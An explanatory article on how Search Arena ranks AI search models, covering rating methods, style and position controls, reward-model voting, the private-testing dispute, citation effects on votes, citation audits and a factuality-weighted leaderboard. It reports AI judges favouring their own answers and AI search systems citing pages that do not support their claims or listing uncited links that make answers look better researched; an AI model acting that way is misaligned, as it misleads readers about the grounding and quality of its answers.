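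Arena removes some of the least informative votes before it fits the ratings. In July 2025 it began to limit how many votes it keeps on the most frequently repeated prompts, which filtered out about 10 percent of all votes. Attempts to make a model reveal its identity accounted for less than 4 percent more. In September it added a filter for users with statistically anomalous voting patterns. These figures come from Arena's log and cover the whole platform, so the shares for search votes may differ.

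### One ranking for many kinds of question

The overall rating averages over all submitted questions. Miroyan and colleagues also fitted separate ratings to parts of the 2025 data. "Factual" here covers factual lookup and information synthesis, and the number in brackets is the rank.

| Model | All | Factual | Non-factual | English | Other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemini-2.5-pro | 1151 (1) | 1156 (1) | 1144 (1) | 1147 (1) | 1158 (1) |
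| sonar-reasoning-pro-high | 1150 (1) | 1161 (1) | 1143 (1) | 1138 (1) | 1174 (1) |
| sonar-pro-high | 1130 (1) | 1110 (3) | 1144 (1) | 1126 (1) | 1136 (2) |
| gemini-2.5-flash | 1072 (5) | 1095 (3) | 1059 (7) | 1061 (6) | 1098 (3) |

The table uses Arena's older convention, which gave each model the best rank its interval allowed, so three models share first place overall.

The ratings show the same split as the win rates. On non-factual prompts, sonar-pro-high shares first place, but on factual ones it ties with four other models for third, and sonar-reasoning-pro-high would beat it in 57 percent of decisive battles. The ratings also vary by language. Gemini 2.5 Pro is 9 points ahead of sonar-reasoning-pro-high in English and 16 points behind it in other languages, though the two share first place in both.

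Each column has its own scale, so ratings can be compared between models within a column but not across columns. These ratings are also less certain than the overall ones because they come from smaller samples. Still, sonar-pro-high drops enough to matter to someone who mainly wants facts, and the overall ranking doesn't show that drop.

### Adjusting for length, position and company

Voters may prefer an answer for its length or its number of citations. To estimate how closely such a property goes with winning, researchers add it to the Bradley–Terry model as a control feature:

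ln(P / (1 − P)) = β_A − β_B + γ₁x₁ + γ₂x₂ + …

Here P is the chance that A beats B. Each x is the difference between the two answers in one feature, such as length, scaled so that the features are comparable. The model estimates the coefficients γ together with the strengths. With a coefficient of 0.2, a one-unit advantage in a feature raises the chance of winning an otherwise even contest from 50 to 55 percent.

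The strengths now estimate how the models would compare if their answers were equal in all the listed properties. In the 2025 data, the coefficients for length and citation count were both positive. When Miroyan and colleagues controlled for length, citation count and types of source at once, the ratings moved closer together, most clearly among Perplexity's top three models. In Arena's earlier analysis of 7,000 votes, the top six models all lost points.

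A long answer may win because it covers more of the question. If better models also tend to write longer answers, controlling for length removes some of their real advantage, so the adjusted ranking is not necessarily fairer. Miroyan and colleagues describe their analysis as purely correlational and note that accuracy and coverage may correlate with citation count. The adjusted ratings are most useful for checking how much of a lead disappears after controlling for visible features such as length.

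Arena hasn't settled on how to adjust search rankings for style. On 26 August 2025 it made the plain Bradley–Terry ranking the default for search, because style had different effects in search than in ordinary chat and Arena wanted to study those effects first.

Arena does use the method for the converted direct-chat battles that it has counted since May 2026, with one feature for the bias toward the model on the left and one for the bias toward the company behind the earlier turns. If A is the model on the left, the equation can take this form:

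ln(P / (1 − P)) = β_A − β_B + γ₁d + γ₂s

The variable d is 1 in a converted battle and 0 in an ordinary one. The variable s is 1 if only A comes from the same company as the earlier turns, −1 if only B does, and 0 otherwise. Their coefficients account for the two advantages, so that the models' strengths don't include them.

Correcting for position is sound, because appearing on the left doesn't make a model better. Correcting for company is less clear-cut, because a Google model may be better than others at continuing a conversation that another Google model began. In that case, Arena removes some real quality. The correction still makes sense for a ranking meant for people starting a new conversation. A single coefficient also assumes that the advantage is equally large for every company.

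The converted battles also affect the ratings because they contain no ties. If ordinary ties count as half wins, they pull ratings together, so a growing share of battles without ties should spread the ratings out a little. A gap that widened after May 2026 therefore doesn't necessarily mean that one model improved. Arena warned that scores might shift slightly as it added the converted votes from March to May. The converted votes also give Arena more votes per day and narrower intervals.

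### Predicting votes with a model

A new model needs thousands of votes before its rating settles, which can take days. Arena (2026) introduced AutoEval on 30 July to provide a provisional rating sooner. It uses a reward model, trained on millions of Arena votes to predict how much people would like any answer to a prompt and express that as a single score.

AutoEval first samples real prompts from the site, each with an answer that some other model gave. The new model then answers the same prompts. The reward model scores both answers and turns the two scores, s_A and s_B, into a fractional vote:

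vote for A = e^(s_A) / (e^(s_A) + e^(s_B))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, applied to single answers instead of whole models. Finally, Arena combines these artificial votes with the human votes on the other models and calculates a rating in the usual way. The process takes less than an hour. The leaderboard labels the result "AutoEval" and updates it when enough people have voted.

To test AutoEval, Arena trained a reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and used it to rate the models released after that. The resulting ranking had a rank correlation above 0.98 with the ranking from human votes, where 1 is a perfect match. In head-to-head comparisons among more than 40 models, AutoEval picked the better model over 90 percent of the time when their ratings were more than 10 points apart, and every time when the gap exceeded 15.

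A high correlation is easier to reach when the models range from very strong to very weak, so the results for close pairs are more informative. AutoEval can show whether a new model belongs near the top or in the middle. It would be of little help in ranking models as close as the seven behind the leader on the March search board, which were within 12 points of one another and which human votes couldn't separate either.

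AutoEval covers text, vision, image generation and coding, but not search. Search would probably be harder, because a good answer may depend on news that appeared after the reward model was trained. The reward model learns from votes, so it will also learn any biases the voters have. Its success at predicting preferences therefore doesn't show that those preferences are right.

A cheaper alternative is to ask an ordinary language model which of two answers is better. Arena found that its text reward model predicted people's choices 8 to 10 percent more accurately than judges such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Arena (2026) also reported on 30 September that such judges choose their own answers 70 percent more often than people choose them. If the figure is a relative increase, a model whose answers people chose in 40 of 100 battles would itself choose them in 68.

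Some of this apparent self-preference may come from lack of knowledge, since a judge that got a hard question wrong is also likely to misjudge other models' answers to it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, compared how often judges chose their own wrong answers with how often they chose wrong answers from other models. With this baseline, only 51 percent of the initial findings of self-preference remained statistically significant. The bias therefore seems to be real in many cases but smaller than simple counts suggest. A leaderboard judged by one of its own competitors would still need a correction for this bias that a leaderboard of human votes doesn't.

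### The dispute over private testing

All of these methods assume that the models reached the leaderboard under the same conditions. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, argued that this was not true of Chatbot Arena. Several of its authors worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the site.

Their first criticism was that some large companies could privately test several unreleased versions of a model under code names, see how each one scored and publish only the best. They counted 27 such versions from Meta before it released Llama 4.

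Picking the highest-scoring of several versions can inflate a rating even if all the versions are equally good. With an interval of ±10, the standard error of a rating is about 5 points. The highest-scoring of 27 identical versions will on average score about two standard errors, or 10 points, too high. On the March 2026 search board, 10 points is almost the gap between second and eighth place.

The second charge was that companies had unequal access to data. According to The Decoder's report on the paper, models from OpenAI and Google accounted for 61.4 percent of the data collected, and the site showed some of their models far more often than other companies' models. Developers can use such data for training. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, a model trained on more Arena data did better in Arena-style comparisons but slightly worse on other tests.

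Arena replied that any developer could submit models, and that it wasn't unfair to the others if one company chose to submit more. It also saw little point in publishing scores for unreleased models, since the public couldn't try them. Open submission addresses the complaint about who may take part, though a small laboratory can hardly afford to build 27 versions. The statistical problem remains, because picking the best of many noisy scores inflates the result no matter how many companies are allowed to do it.

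Since September 2025, Arena has addressed that problem by marking the scores of models it tested anonymously before release as "preliminary" until enough new votes come in. Luck in the old votes doesn't carry over to the new ones, so the inflation should fade. But a company that used the tests to learn what voters like keeps that advantage.

The dispute was about text chat and largely doesn't apply to the 2025 search data, because Miroyan and colleagues reported that there were no unreleased models and no early access to the data. Some models still appeared in more battles than others, partly because they joined at different times and partly because the platform sampled them at different rates.

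Their assurance covers only seven weeks in the spring of 2025. Arena's rule on preliminary scores makes no exception for search, so companies may have tested models there privately since then. The votes are somewhat less concentrated than those in the critique. Adding up the models' vote counts on Arena's March 2026 board gives Anthropic 27 percent of all appearances, OpenAI and Google 22 percent each, xAI 19 percent and Perplexity 9 percent. The remaining 1 percent belongs to Diffbot, which had the only openly licensed entry among the 23.

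## What makes an answer win: length, citations and sources

In the 12,652 published Search Arena votes, answers won more often when they were longer or had more citations. Miroyan and colleagues estimated both associations with control features in the Bradley–Terry model. They standardized these features, so one unit is roughly a typical gap between the two answers in a battle. The last column of the table gives the chance that an answer with a one-unit advantage beats an answer from an equally strong model.

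| Property of the answer | Coefficient | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Length, all prompts | 0.334 | 58.3% |
| Length, factual lookups only | 0.156 | 53.9% |
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 55.2% |
| Cites technical sites | 0.073 | 51.8% |
| Cites community sites and blogs | 0.061 | 51.5% |
| Cites social media | 0.057 | 51.4% |
| Cites Wikipedia | −0.071 | 48.2% |

A typical advantage in length is therefore associated with a larger edge in a single battle than the leader had over second place on the March 2026 leaderboard, where the leader's win rate against second place was about 55 percent.

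Length matters less than half as much for factual lookups as it does overall, though its coefficient is still positive and significant in every category of request. Someone who asks who invented lambda calculus has little use for a long answer. The models already adjust for this to some extent, averaging 168 words for lookups, 393 for analysis and 423 for creative requests.

The number of citations was most strongly associated with winning on requests for analysis, and had no significant association with winning on requests for guidance, such as how to install a program. Readers can partly judge instructions by whether the steps make sense, but most can't check the facts in an analysis of nuclear energy just by reading it, so they may rely more on the links.

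Arena's analysis of the first 7,000 votes gave similar figures, 0.255 for length and 0.234 for citations. Arena first asked a language model for 25 hypotheses about how winning answers differ from losing ones, then tested them. The three properties that distinguished winning answers were length, citations and particular kinds of source. The two sets of votes overlap, so the later result uses more votes but doesn't independently confirm the earlier one.

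### Which sites the answers cite

The effects of source type are at most about a third as large as the effect of citation count. Miroyan and colleagues held the number of citations constant and sorted the cited pages by web address. The sorting is crude. Any address that contains "blog" counts as a community site, Microsoft's website counts as a technical site along with GitHub and Stack Overflow, and wikiHow is in the same group as Wikipedia.

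A reading of some losing answers that cited Wikipedia suggests two reasons for its negative coefficient. Its articles are often long and broad, so they may not address the user's question directly, and they are a poor source for news. In one example, an answer to a sports news question cited Wikipedia and lost to one that cited a news outlet's sports pages.

Voters may have rewarded answers that cite technical sites for their solutions rather than their citations, since an answer that cites the right Stack Overflow thread has probably also found the solution. A large number of questions about code can't alone explain these sites' popularity, because both answers in a battle respond to the same question.

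These source effects are less certain than those of length and citation count. In the first 7,000 votes, only community sites and YouTube had significant positive coefficients, and neither remained significant once Arena controlled for length, citation count and source type together. Wikipedia had no significant effect in those votes.

Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, used the full dataset to test whether voters cared which news outlets an answer cited. Among 1,534 decisive votes on pairs in which both answers cited news, neither the quality nor the political leaning of the outlets was significantly associated with winning. However, voters rarely saw low-quality or right-leaning outlets, so the test had little chance of detecting a preference for or against them. Between 90 and 96 percent of the news citations with a quality rating went to high-quality outlets,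 depending on the provider, and about 1 percent or fewer went to right-leaning ones.

In the same subset, length still predicted winning but citation count did not. The sample may have been too small to detect an effect of citation count, or extra citations may add less when both answers already cite a newspaper.

### Reasoning models and longer search results

Models that wrote out reasoning steps before answering did not always win more battles in the 2025 ranking. The top two models both did this, and each won about 67 percent of its battles, which Miroyan and colleagues take as a sign that reasoning helps. But sonar-pro-high came third without reasoning, at 64 percent, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which did use reasoning, won only half of its battles.

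The cleanest comparison is between sonar-reasoning-pro-high and sonar-pro-high, which use the same search module. The reasoning version won 66.6 percent of its battles and the other won 63.7 percent, with overlapping confidence intervals. The reasoning version gave fewer citations, with more of them to blogs and community sites and fewer to Wikipedia, so a model can evidently do well without maximizing its citations.

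In the full dataset, unlike in the first 7,000 votes, sonar-pro won more often when it was set to retrieve more web text, but GPT-4o did not. This may be because the setting clearly changed what voters saw only in sonar-pro's answers, which were longer and cited more sources on the high setting. OpenAI's models wrote answers of similar length on every setting, and in the early data they all cited only two to two and a half sources on average. The votes can't show whether sonar-pro won more often because its information was better or because its answers looked more thorough.

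### Whether the cited page has to support the claim

Miroyan and colleagues tested whether voters preferred answers whose citations supported their claims. They sampled 780 conversations, about 100 for each of eight intents, and downloaded more than 20,000 cited web pages. For sites such as Reddit and YouTube, they used official interfaces or video transcripts where they could. They excluded samples whose pages they couldn't retrieve because of technical problems, access restrictions or licensing concerns.

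Gemini 2.5 Flash then split each answer into claims and paired every claim with the page cited for it. Next, it read each claim with its page and labeled the page as supporting the claim, irrelevant to it or contradicting it. Suppose an answer says a laptop's battery lasts 14 hours and cites a review. The review supports the claim if it reports 14 hours, contradicts it if it reports nine, and is irrelevant if it never mentions the battery. Human experts checked a subset of the results.

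The researchers then counted the pairs of each kind in every answer and added the three counts to the Bradley–Terry model. The coefficient was 0.285 for supporting citations and 0.273 for irrelevant ones, which correspond to win probabilities of 57.1 and 56.8 percent. Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

The paper's abstract concludes that the number of citations influences voters even when the cited page doesn't support the claim. The design can't establish that, because nobody varied the citations while keeping the rest of the answer fixed. An answer with many irrelevant citations also tends to contain many claims. If voters like answers that make many claims, both coefficients will be positive whether or not voters notice the links. The paper's description of this step doesn't mention a control for length, which would have removed part of the problem.

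The two coefficients may also be less nearly equal than they look. Even if all 780 conversations had ended in a decisive vote, the margin of error would be about ±0.14 for each coefficient and about ±0.2 for the difference between them, so this sample could have missed a moderate preference for supporting citations. The coefficients are per standard unit, and a standard unit of supporting citations may contain more citations than a standard unit of irrelevant ones.

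The label "irrelevant" covers both serious and minor mismatches. When Miroyan and colleagues inspected pairs with this label, they found invented connections, pages on a related subject, and claims that went slightly beyond the source. The labeling model had no category for partial support. The result for contradictions may lack statistical significance only because there were too few of them to measure an effect.

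The study therefore gives no sign that voters distinguished good citations from bad ones, but it doesn't establish that bad citations win votes.

### Researchers vote differently

Voters with expert knowledge do seem to distinguish them. *SciArena* (2025) reports the same kind of analysis for 20,832 votes on scientific questions. The voters were 102 researchers who had each published at least two peer-reviewed papers and received an hour of training. The model o4-mini labeled the citations. The table compares the *SciArena* coefficients with those from Search Arena.

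| Property of the answer | Search Arena | SciArena |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.334 | 0.141 |
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 0.039 |
| Supporting citations | 0.285 | 0.155 |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.273 | −0.154 (includes contradicting ones) |

An answer with one more unit of bad citations had a 46 percent chance of winning in SciArena and a 57 percent chance in Search Arena. Training and expertise probably both contribute to this difference. The citation format may also contribute, because SciArena's citations give authors and years, and a specialist may recognize a misplaced paper without opening it. Few people could spot a misplaced laptop review from a numbered link.

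The two platforms also differ in their questions, models and labeling methods, so voters alone may not explain the contrast. It does show that a ranking based on votes can penalize bad citations.

### Experiments on citations and trust

Experiments can show whether citations themselves raise trust, because the researchers decide who sees them. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) recruited 4,927 adults representative of the US population and showed them Google's AI answers to nine questions on subjects such as gun control and vaccine schedules. Some participants saw the answers with reference links, and others saw the same answers without links. Participants rated accuracy, believability, bias, completeness and trustworthiness on a seven-point scale, and Li and Aral averaged these ratings to measure trust.

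Adding links raised trust by 0.091 points, equivalent to one person in eleven giving a rating one point higher. The increase was significant for three of the nine questions. Trust differed by only 0.021 points between valid links and those that were invented, broken or otherwise invalid, and this difference was not significant.

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, let 303 people ask ten questions each. ChatGPT answered in up to three sentences, with zero, one or five citations, and the participants rated their trust from 1 to 10. Some saw links that a search engine had found for the answer, and others saw random links taken from other participants' questions. Citations raised trust by 0.394 points, and five raised it no more than one did. When the links were random, the gain was 0.268 points smaller.

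Random links therefore kept only about 0.13 points of the benefit, which is weak evidence that they helped at all. The margins of error are also too narrow, because the analysis treats some 3,000 ratings as independent although each person gave ten. The result still differs from that of Li and Aral, whose participants did not distinguish between valid and invalid links. This may be because an invented link can look plausible, while a link taken from another question is often obviously out of place.

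The two experiments suggest that citations make an answer more convincing before anyone has checked them. The effects are small. Both experiments measured trust in a single answer rather than a choice between two, so they can't show how much of the 0.209 in Search Arena comes from the links themselves.

### How often readers open the links

People rarely check citations. In a study by Ding and colleagues, participants moved the mouse over a citation, which displayed its web address, for 9.8 percent of the answers that had one. People who checked an answer's citations tended to trust it less. When they checked random citations, their average trust was 7.55, no higher than the 7.73 for answers without citations.

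*Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), a user study of several chatbots, found slightly more interest in references. ChatGPT had the highest rates, about 22 percent for hovering over references and 12 percent for clicking on them. Satisfaction stayed high on most of the systems, even when their references were less accurate.

Outside experiments, people can click on cited sources far less often. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) draws on a month of browsing by a representative panel of 900 people in the United States. They clicked on a cited source in about 1 percent of their visits to AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places above its search results. Participants in an experiment know they are being watched, while people using Google often want only a quick answer.

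Miroyan and colleagues don't report how often Search Arena's voters opened a link. Volunteers who compare two answers may be more careful than the average Google user. But if even 80 percent of them voted without opening a link, most votes could reflect the quality of a citation only indirectly, for example when a claim looked wrong or a link pointed to an unlikely site. That would explain why supporting and irrelevant citations had such similar coefficients.

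King and colleagues describe the same pattern more favorably. They say that references make an answer feel grounded and credible even if users don't click on them, and that transparency earns trust. Links do let readers check an answer, but readers who don't click on them haven't learned whether the sources support it.

### How often citations fail

Audits show that too many citations fail to support their claims for readers to reasonably trust them without checking. The founding audit, *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang, 2023), demonstrated a gap between apparent and actual support, according to the survey *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026).

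Later audits give different estimates of the gap. *DeepTRACE* (2025) found that citation accuracy ranged from 40 to 80 percent across systems. It covered both ordinary AI search engines and deep research systems, which search for longer and write reports. Some deep research systems also made many claims that their own sources didn't support. In Perplexity's reports, 97.5 percent of statements lacked such support. Many systems also listed links they never cited in the text, which makes an answer look better researched than it is.

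*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports higher figures on a benchmark of 100 research tasks, from 78 percent accurate citations for OpenAI's deep research system to 94 percent for Claude with search. In another benchmark, based on real requests to Perplexity, the best system scored only 65 percent for citation quality. The survey of generative engines cites another study, in which about 11 percent of 98,020 claims had insufficient support.

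In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) report the largest of these audits. They put 11,200 questions from 28 Stack Exchange communities to ten search models from five providers, downloaded the cited pages and evaluated 761,495 pairs of a sentence and its cited page. A language model scored each sentence on a five-point scale for faithfulness to its source, and scores of 1 or 2 counted as failures. By this standard, 30.6 percent of citations failed, ranging from 12.3 to 44.9 percent across models.

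They also scored whether the type of source suited the subject, since a personal blog might be fine for a cooking question but not for a medical one. On this measure, 27.1 percent failed, and models that did well on one measure often did badly on the other. GPT-5 chose suitable sources in 92 percent of cases but misrepresented 42 percent of them. Claude Haiku misrepresented only 12 percent, but 30 percent of its sources were unsuitable.

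Seo and colleagues could download only 58 percent of the distinct pages, and the missing ones were mostly forums and question-and-answer sites. They conclude that their failure rates are lower bounds. This is convincing for suitability, since forums often count as unsuitable, but a forum being blocked is no reason to think a model misquoted it. The method may even overstate unfaithfulness, because a sentence that combines facts from two pages can fail when checked against each page separately.

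Differences like these help explain why the audits disagree. If a claim has one good citation and one bad one, an audit that counts claims can pass it, while an audit that counts citations records a failure. The failure rate for a given product is therefore uncertain, and newer models have replaced many of those tested. Still, failure rates above 10 percent are common enough that readers can expect an answer with several citations to have at least one wrong fairly often.

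The number of citations is a poor guide to their quality, so a voter who prefers the answer with more links won't necessarily get better citations. In the audit by Seo and colleagues, as answers cited more sources, the share of citations that were unfaithful fell from 35 to 28 percent, but the share that pointed to unsuitable pages rose from 22 to 31 percent.

### What controlling for length and citations removes

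One response is to publish a ranking that controls for these features. Controlling for them brings the scores in the 2025 data closer together, because the models that won most also tended to write longer answers and cite more sources.

Under the rating formula, a coefficient of 0.334 equals 0.334 × 400 / ln 10, or 58 rating points, and 0.209 equals 36 points. If one model's answers average one unit longer than another's, controlling for length reduces its lead by 58 points. Only 37 points separated first place from fourth on the 2025 leaderboard. In Arena's early data, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote nearly twice as much as most models from Perplexity and OpenAI, and sonar-pro-high cited two to three times as many sources as the Gemini models, so such adjustments could easily change the order.

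The length coefficient comes mainly from comparing battles between the same models. If A wins more often against B when its answer is longer than usual, the coefficient is positive. But the longer answer may have compared four laptops where a shorter one compared two. The coefficient then combines two effects:

γ ≈ preference for length itself + (value of extra content × extra content per unit of length)

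The votes show only the combined effect of extra content and length itself. If half of the 0.334 comes from extra content, then 29 of the 58 points reflect real quality. Both rankings would then be wrong, because the adjustment removes those 29 points from any model that habitually covers more, and without it a model that pads its answers keeps the other 29.

Measuring the content separately can help, and it can also change the result completely. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reanalyzed 12,249 decisive SciArena votes. Alongside length and citation count, they included how much of an answer's content was missing from the other answer and how diverse its sources were. They measured diversity by entropy:

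diversity = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of an answer's citations that go to source i. An answer that cites the same paper ten times has a diversity of 0, and one that cites ten papers once each has a diversity of 3.3.

In this model, one standard deviation more diversity raised the chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points, and one standard deviation more unique content raised it by 4.2. More citations lowered it by 3.5 points, although the original SciArena analysis had found a small positive coefficient for citation count. In a smaller set of 169 comparisons, diversity was again positively associated with winning and citation count negatively. The researchers apparently liked a wide range of sources and disliked repeated citations of the same few, and a simple citation count doesn't separate the two. Hou and colleagues also left out ties and used a different statistical model,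 so the added features may not account for the whole change in the citation coefficient. Their results are also correlational.

An adjusted ranking thus depends on which features its designers control for. Controlling for irrelevant citations would be easier to defend than controlling for all citations, because a link that doesn't support its claim is of little use to readers. But it would require retrieving and checking every cited page. Miroyan and colleagues limited their check to about 800 conversations because of scraping problems and the cost of running the labeling model.

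### Training on the votes

The same choice arises when developers use the votes for training. Olmo 3's developers used the Search Arena data this way, but the poster by Miroyan and colleagues doesn't report whether the training changed how the model cites. The closest experiment, by Singh and colleagues, was on ordinary chat rather than search.

If a reward model reproduced the Search Arena coefficients, it would reward an irrelevant citation almost as much as a supporting one, and training a language model with it would do little to encourage checking sources.

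Replacing the voters with language models doesn't solve this problem by itself. Hou and colleagues had four models, without access to the cited pages, judge the same answers as the human experts. In the smaller dataset, an increase of one standard deviation in mismatches between in-text citations and the reference list lowered an answer's chance of winning with the experts by 10 percentage points, but had no significant effect on the judgments of any of the four models.

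## Whether the preferred answer is the accurate one

Answers that win votes for their length or their links may also be more accurate. One way to find out is to give the same models questions with known answers and compare their ranking by accuracy with their ranking by votes. Miroyan and colleagues did this for ten of the models in their 2025 study. Because search models are expensive to run, the researchers gave all ten the same random sample of 500 questions.

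The votes were compared with results from SimpleQA, which tests short factual answers, and ArenaHard-v2, which tests general chat quality by having a language model judge answers to difficult prompts from Text Arena. The table shows seven of the ten models.

| Model | Search Arena win rate | SimpleQA accuracy | ArenaHard-v2 win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemini-2.5-pro | 66.7% | 90.6% | 33.5% |
| sonar-reasoning-pro-high | 66.6% | 91.8% | 28.3% |
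| sonar-pro-high | 63.7% | 93.2% | 43.4% |
| sonar-pro | 57.5% | 92.6% | 39.9% |
| gemini-2.0-flash | 41.7% | 89.2% | 13.4% |
| gpt-4o-search-high | 34.8% | 89.4% | 16.6% |
| gpt-4o-mini-search | 29.3% | 91.2% | 8.3% |

Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree. It takes every possible pair of models and counts how often both rankings put the same one ahead:

τ = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / all pairs

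Kendall's tau is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings, and near 0 for unrelated ones. Ten models form 45 pairs. Search Arena and ArenaHard-v2 agree on 35 of them and disagree on 10, so tau is (35 − 10)/45, or 0.556. For SimpleQA, Miroyan and colleagues report 0.422. Two pairs of models have identical SimpleQA scores. The published scores give 0.422 if both ties count as agreement, but 0.378 if they count as neither agreement nor disagreement.

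The agreement with SimpleQA is weak. Two unrelated rankings of ten models would have a tau at least as far from zero as 0.422 about one time in ten. The contrast with ArenaHard-v2 is also smaller than it looks from the two coefficients, since it amounts to three of the 45 pairs of models.

### Why SimpleQA could not separate the models

All ten models scored between 89 and 93 percent on SimpleQA. With 500 questions, a score near 91 percent has a margin of error of about 2.5 points, so even the intervals of the best and worst models overlap. Much of the SimpleQA order is therefore luck, and other rankings can't be expected to match it closely. Researchers call such a test saturated. Search is a large part of why the scores are so close, because turning it on raised the Gemini models to around 90 percent.

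SimpleQA is saturated, but its scores can still rule out an explanation for the votes. The small gpt-4o-mini-search scored slightly higher on SimpleQA than Gemini 2.5 Pro but won less than half as often in Search Arena. Voters clearly cared about something other than a model's ability to look up short facts. That could have been style, or it could have been accuracy on the harder questions that SimpleQA doesn't cover.

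Using only the votes on factual prompts barely improves agreement with SimpleQA. In the published win rates, this swaps the top two models and leaves the other eight in the same order, which brings tau to 0.467 by the same counting rule. Agreement with ArenaHard-v2 is lower on the factual prompts (0.511) than on the rest (0.644). Miroyan and colleagues expected this, because ArenaHard-v2 has more creative writing and problem solving.

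A test can also be too hard to separate models. The same 2025 models scored close to zero on BrowseComp, whose questions require long searches. In October 2026, however, Steel.dev's leaderboard of published scores listed GPT-6 Astra at 91.5 percent, Kimi K3 at 91.2 and Claude Opus 5 at 90.8. An OpenAI system that runs four agents in parallel reached 92.2 percent.

BrowseComp now has the problem that SimpleQA had in 2025. Its top five single-agent scores lie within 1.4 points of each other, which is less than the margin of error of about 1.6 points for a 1,266-question test at scores near 91 percent. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes a general pattern of tests meant to stay difficult for years becoming saturated within months.

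The BrowseComp scores also depend on the set-up. Qwen3.5 scored 78.6 percent with one method of clearing old text from its working memory and 69.0 percent with another. Claude Opus 5 could use up to 10 million tokens, or word pieces, and a visitor comparing two laptops would not wait for nearly that much work. A high BrowseComp score shows that a system can find an obscure fact given enough time, but it is weaker evidence that the system's quick answers to everyday questions are accurate.

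### How Arena checks the facts

Finding out whether winning answers are accurate requires checking the answers that people voted on. On 14 July 2026, Arena began publishing a ranking for Text Arena and Search Arena that combines the votes with an automated audit of whether the claims in those answers are true.

Arena picks battles at random, then splits each answer into atomic claims, which are single statements that can be true or false on their own. It keeps the claims that are objective, unambiguous and possible to check on the web. For example, it would keep a statement of the US president's age but exclude praise for the president's work or details in a made-up story.

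Next, search agents (models that look for evidence online) estimate the probability that each claim is true. Arena adjusts these estimates using a set of claims whose truth it has already verified. The adjustment is meant to calibrate the estimates, so that about 80 percent of the claims given a probability of 0.8 are true.

Arena then averages the probabilities within each answer. If p_A and p_B are the two averages, the outcome for A can be written as

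y = 1 / (1 + e^(−(p_A − p_B) / T))

This is a soft outcome, which can take any value between 0 (a clear loss) and 1 (a clear win). The temperature T determines how large a gap in truthfulness must be to count as a clear win. Arena sets T so that the soft outcomes vary as much across battles as the human votes do.

Finally, Arena fits a single set of ratings to the votes and the soft outcomes together. It uses the standard Bradley–Terry model for both, and looks for the ratings that minimize a combined loss:

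loss = (1 − w) × loss on votes + w × loss on factuality + small penalty

A loss measures how badly the ratings predict the results. For one battle with outcome y, where the ratings give A a probability P of winning, the loss is −[y ln P + (1 − y) ln(1 − P)]. The penalty discourages extreme ratings. The factuality weight w is 25 percent by default, so the votes count for the other 75 percent.

Some answers contain no claims that Arena can check, and these need separate rules.

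| Answers with checkable claims | Result in the factuality part |
|---|---|
| Both | Soft outcome from the formula |
| Only one, and its claims are true on the whole | Tie |
| Only one, and its claims are false on the whole | Loss for the answer with the claims |
| Neither | No result, but the vote still counts |

An answer therefore never loses on factuality for saying too little. If answers were judged on factuality alone, a model that declined every question would tie or win every comparison that counted. Arena relies on voters to mark such a model down, which they presumably would.

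The default leaderboard still uses votes alone. Users have to select factuality under the "Corrections" filter, and they can't change its weight, according to Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026).

### One battle with invented numbers

Suppose a user asks about a laptop. Answer A makes four checkable claims, with probabilities of being true of 0.98, 0.96, 0.95 and 0.91. Answer B makes five, with probabilities of 0.97, 0.96, 0.94, 0.93 and 0.30. The last claim, about battery life, is probably wrong. The average probabilities are 0.95 for A and 0.82 for B.

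With a temperature of 0.05, also invented, A's outcome on factuality is 1 / (1 + e^(−0.13/0.05)), or 0.93, where 1 is a complete win. But the user liked the extra detail and voted for B, so A's outcome from the vote is 0.

Ignoring the small penalty, the ratings that minimize the loss on this battle alone would give A about a 23 percent chance of winning (0.75 × 0 + 0.25 × 0.93). Without the audit, A's chance would be zero, so the audit reduces B's advantage but doesn't reverse the user's choice.

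If A had made no checkable claims, B's average of 0.82 would presumably count as true on the whole, so the factuality result would be a tie. B's error about battery life would then have no effect on the result, although it gives B nearly a full loss against a careful answer.

The low temperature in this example is realistic. In the 2025 Gemini experiment in Search Arena, 31 percent of votes were ties. If the rest were split equally between wins and losses, the standard deviation of the votes was about 0.42. Soft outcomes can vary that much only if they typically lie near 0.1 or 0.9, so even a modest gap in truthfulness has to count almost as much as a full vote.

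Chance alone often produces such a gap. Suppose, for simplicity, that two models' answers each contain ten independent claims and that the audit is always right. If 91 percent of one model's claims are true and 87 percent of the other's are, the first model will come out ahead in only about 61 percent of audited battles, counting ties as half. That win rate corresponds to a lead of about 80 rating points on factuality alone and up to about 20 points in the combined ranking, more than the gap between second and eighth place on the March 2026 search board.

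Arena says that models that are not factual will be essentially unable to top the leaderboard, and these rough figures mostly support this. The leader on the March board was 35 points ahead of second place. With the 25 percent weight, it would lose that lead if its claims were true about five or six percentage points less often than the runner-up's.

### What the audit found

By July 2026, Arena had labeled more than 700,000 claims from about 40,000 Search Arena battles, and 1.3 million from about 130,000 Text Arena battles.

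| | Search Arena | Text Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Battles with a checkable claim in at least one answer | 88% | 76% |
| Checkable claims per answer | nearly 10 | 5 |
| Claims judged true | 89% | 87% |
| False claims per answer, on average | about 1.1 | about 0.65 |

The last row multiplies the number of claims by the share judged false. Search answers make twice as many claims, so they contain more false ones on average, even though each claim is slightly more likely to be true. The questions in the two arenas also differ. False claims are probably spread unevenly, because a model that misreads one page may get several facts wrong. Many answers may therefore contain no false claims while others contain several.

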